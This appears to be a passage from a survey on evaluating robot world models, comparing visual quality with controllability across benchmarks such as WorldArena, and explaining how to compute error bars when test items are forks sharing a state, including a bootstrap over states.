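Visual quality is a weak guide to usefulness, according to recent surveys. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that controllability (how well the prediction follows the action) is a much better indicator. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that larger video models tend to produce better-looking video but still break physical laws. They also find that simulated success rates can help rank policies even when the rates are wrong.

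The surveys draw on many of the same experiments, so they are not fully independent evidence. For example, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) relies on *World-in-World* (2025) when it questions whether better video scores mean a better simulator. *World-in-World* placed video models inside agents in four interactive environments and found that controllability mattered more for task success than visual quality did.

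Newer benchmarks give similar results. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but only limited gains on measures designed for robots. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested models that also predict touch. Genie Envisioner scored 0.456 for the similarity of its touch predictions but never inserted an HDMI plug, while Vidar scored 0.278 and succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Wan 2.2 had the best touch predictions and succeeded every time, so good predictions may still help. The benchmark tested only three models, and they succeeded at only one task, so it can't show how strongly touch prediction is related to success.

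### Error bars for forks that share a state

Forks from one state have much in common. If a model misreads the room, it may get all of them wrong, so four forks from one state contain less information than four from different states. When every state has k forks and the results within a state have correlation r, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent items by a factor of

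1 + (k − 1)r

Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of 400 items right, and the items are four forks from each of 100 states.

| Correlation within a state | 95% margin of error (points) | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.8 | 400 |
| 0.5 | ±7.6 | 160 |
| 1 | ±9.6 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a score of 60 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of 53 per cent, even though the usual formula would appear to rule out an accuracy that low.

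The correlation is rarely known in advance, but a bootstrap over states takes it into account:

1. Draw 100 states at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the forks from each state drawn, as many times as the state appears.
3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

If several states come from one episode, the builder should resample whole episodes, as Subramanian did. In Zhang and colleagues' driving benchmark, the units to resample are the 72 placements, not the 186 cases.

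Accounting for predictions that come from the same session sometimes changes the interval only slightly. The 354 terminal predictions that Long and colleagues used came from only 76 sessions. Trace2Env beat a plain prompt on them by 9.7 points. Treating the predictions as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7.4 to 12.0 points, and resampling whole sessions gave 7.2 to 12.2. Both systems predicted the same items, so much of the difficulty shared by items in a session probably cancelled out when their scores were subtracted. Comparisons between a base model and its trained version should also test both on the same items and analyse the paired differences.

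Resampling states does not measure how much a model's score on the same test might change if it were retrained with a different random seed. Suppose RLVR beats SFT by an average of 3 points over three training runs of each, and the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the difference is then 4 × √(2/3), or about 3.3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance, however many forks the test contains.
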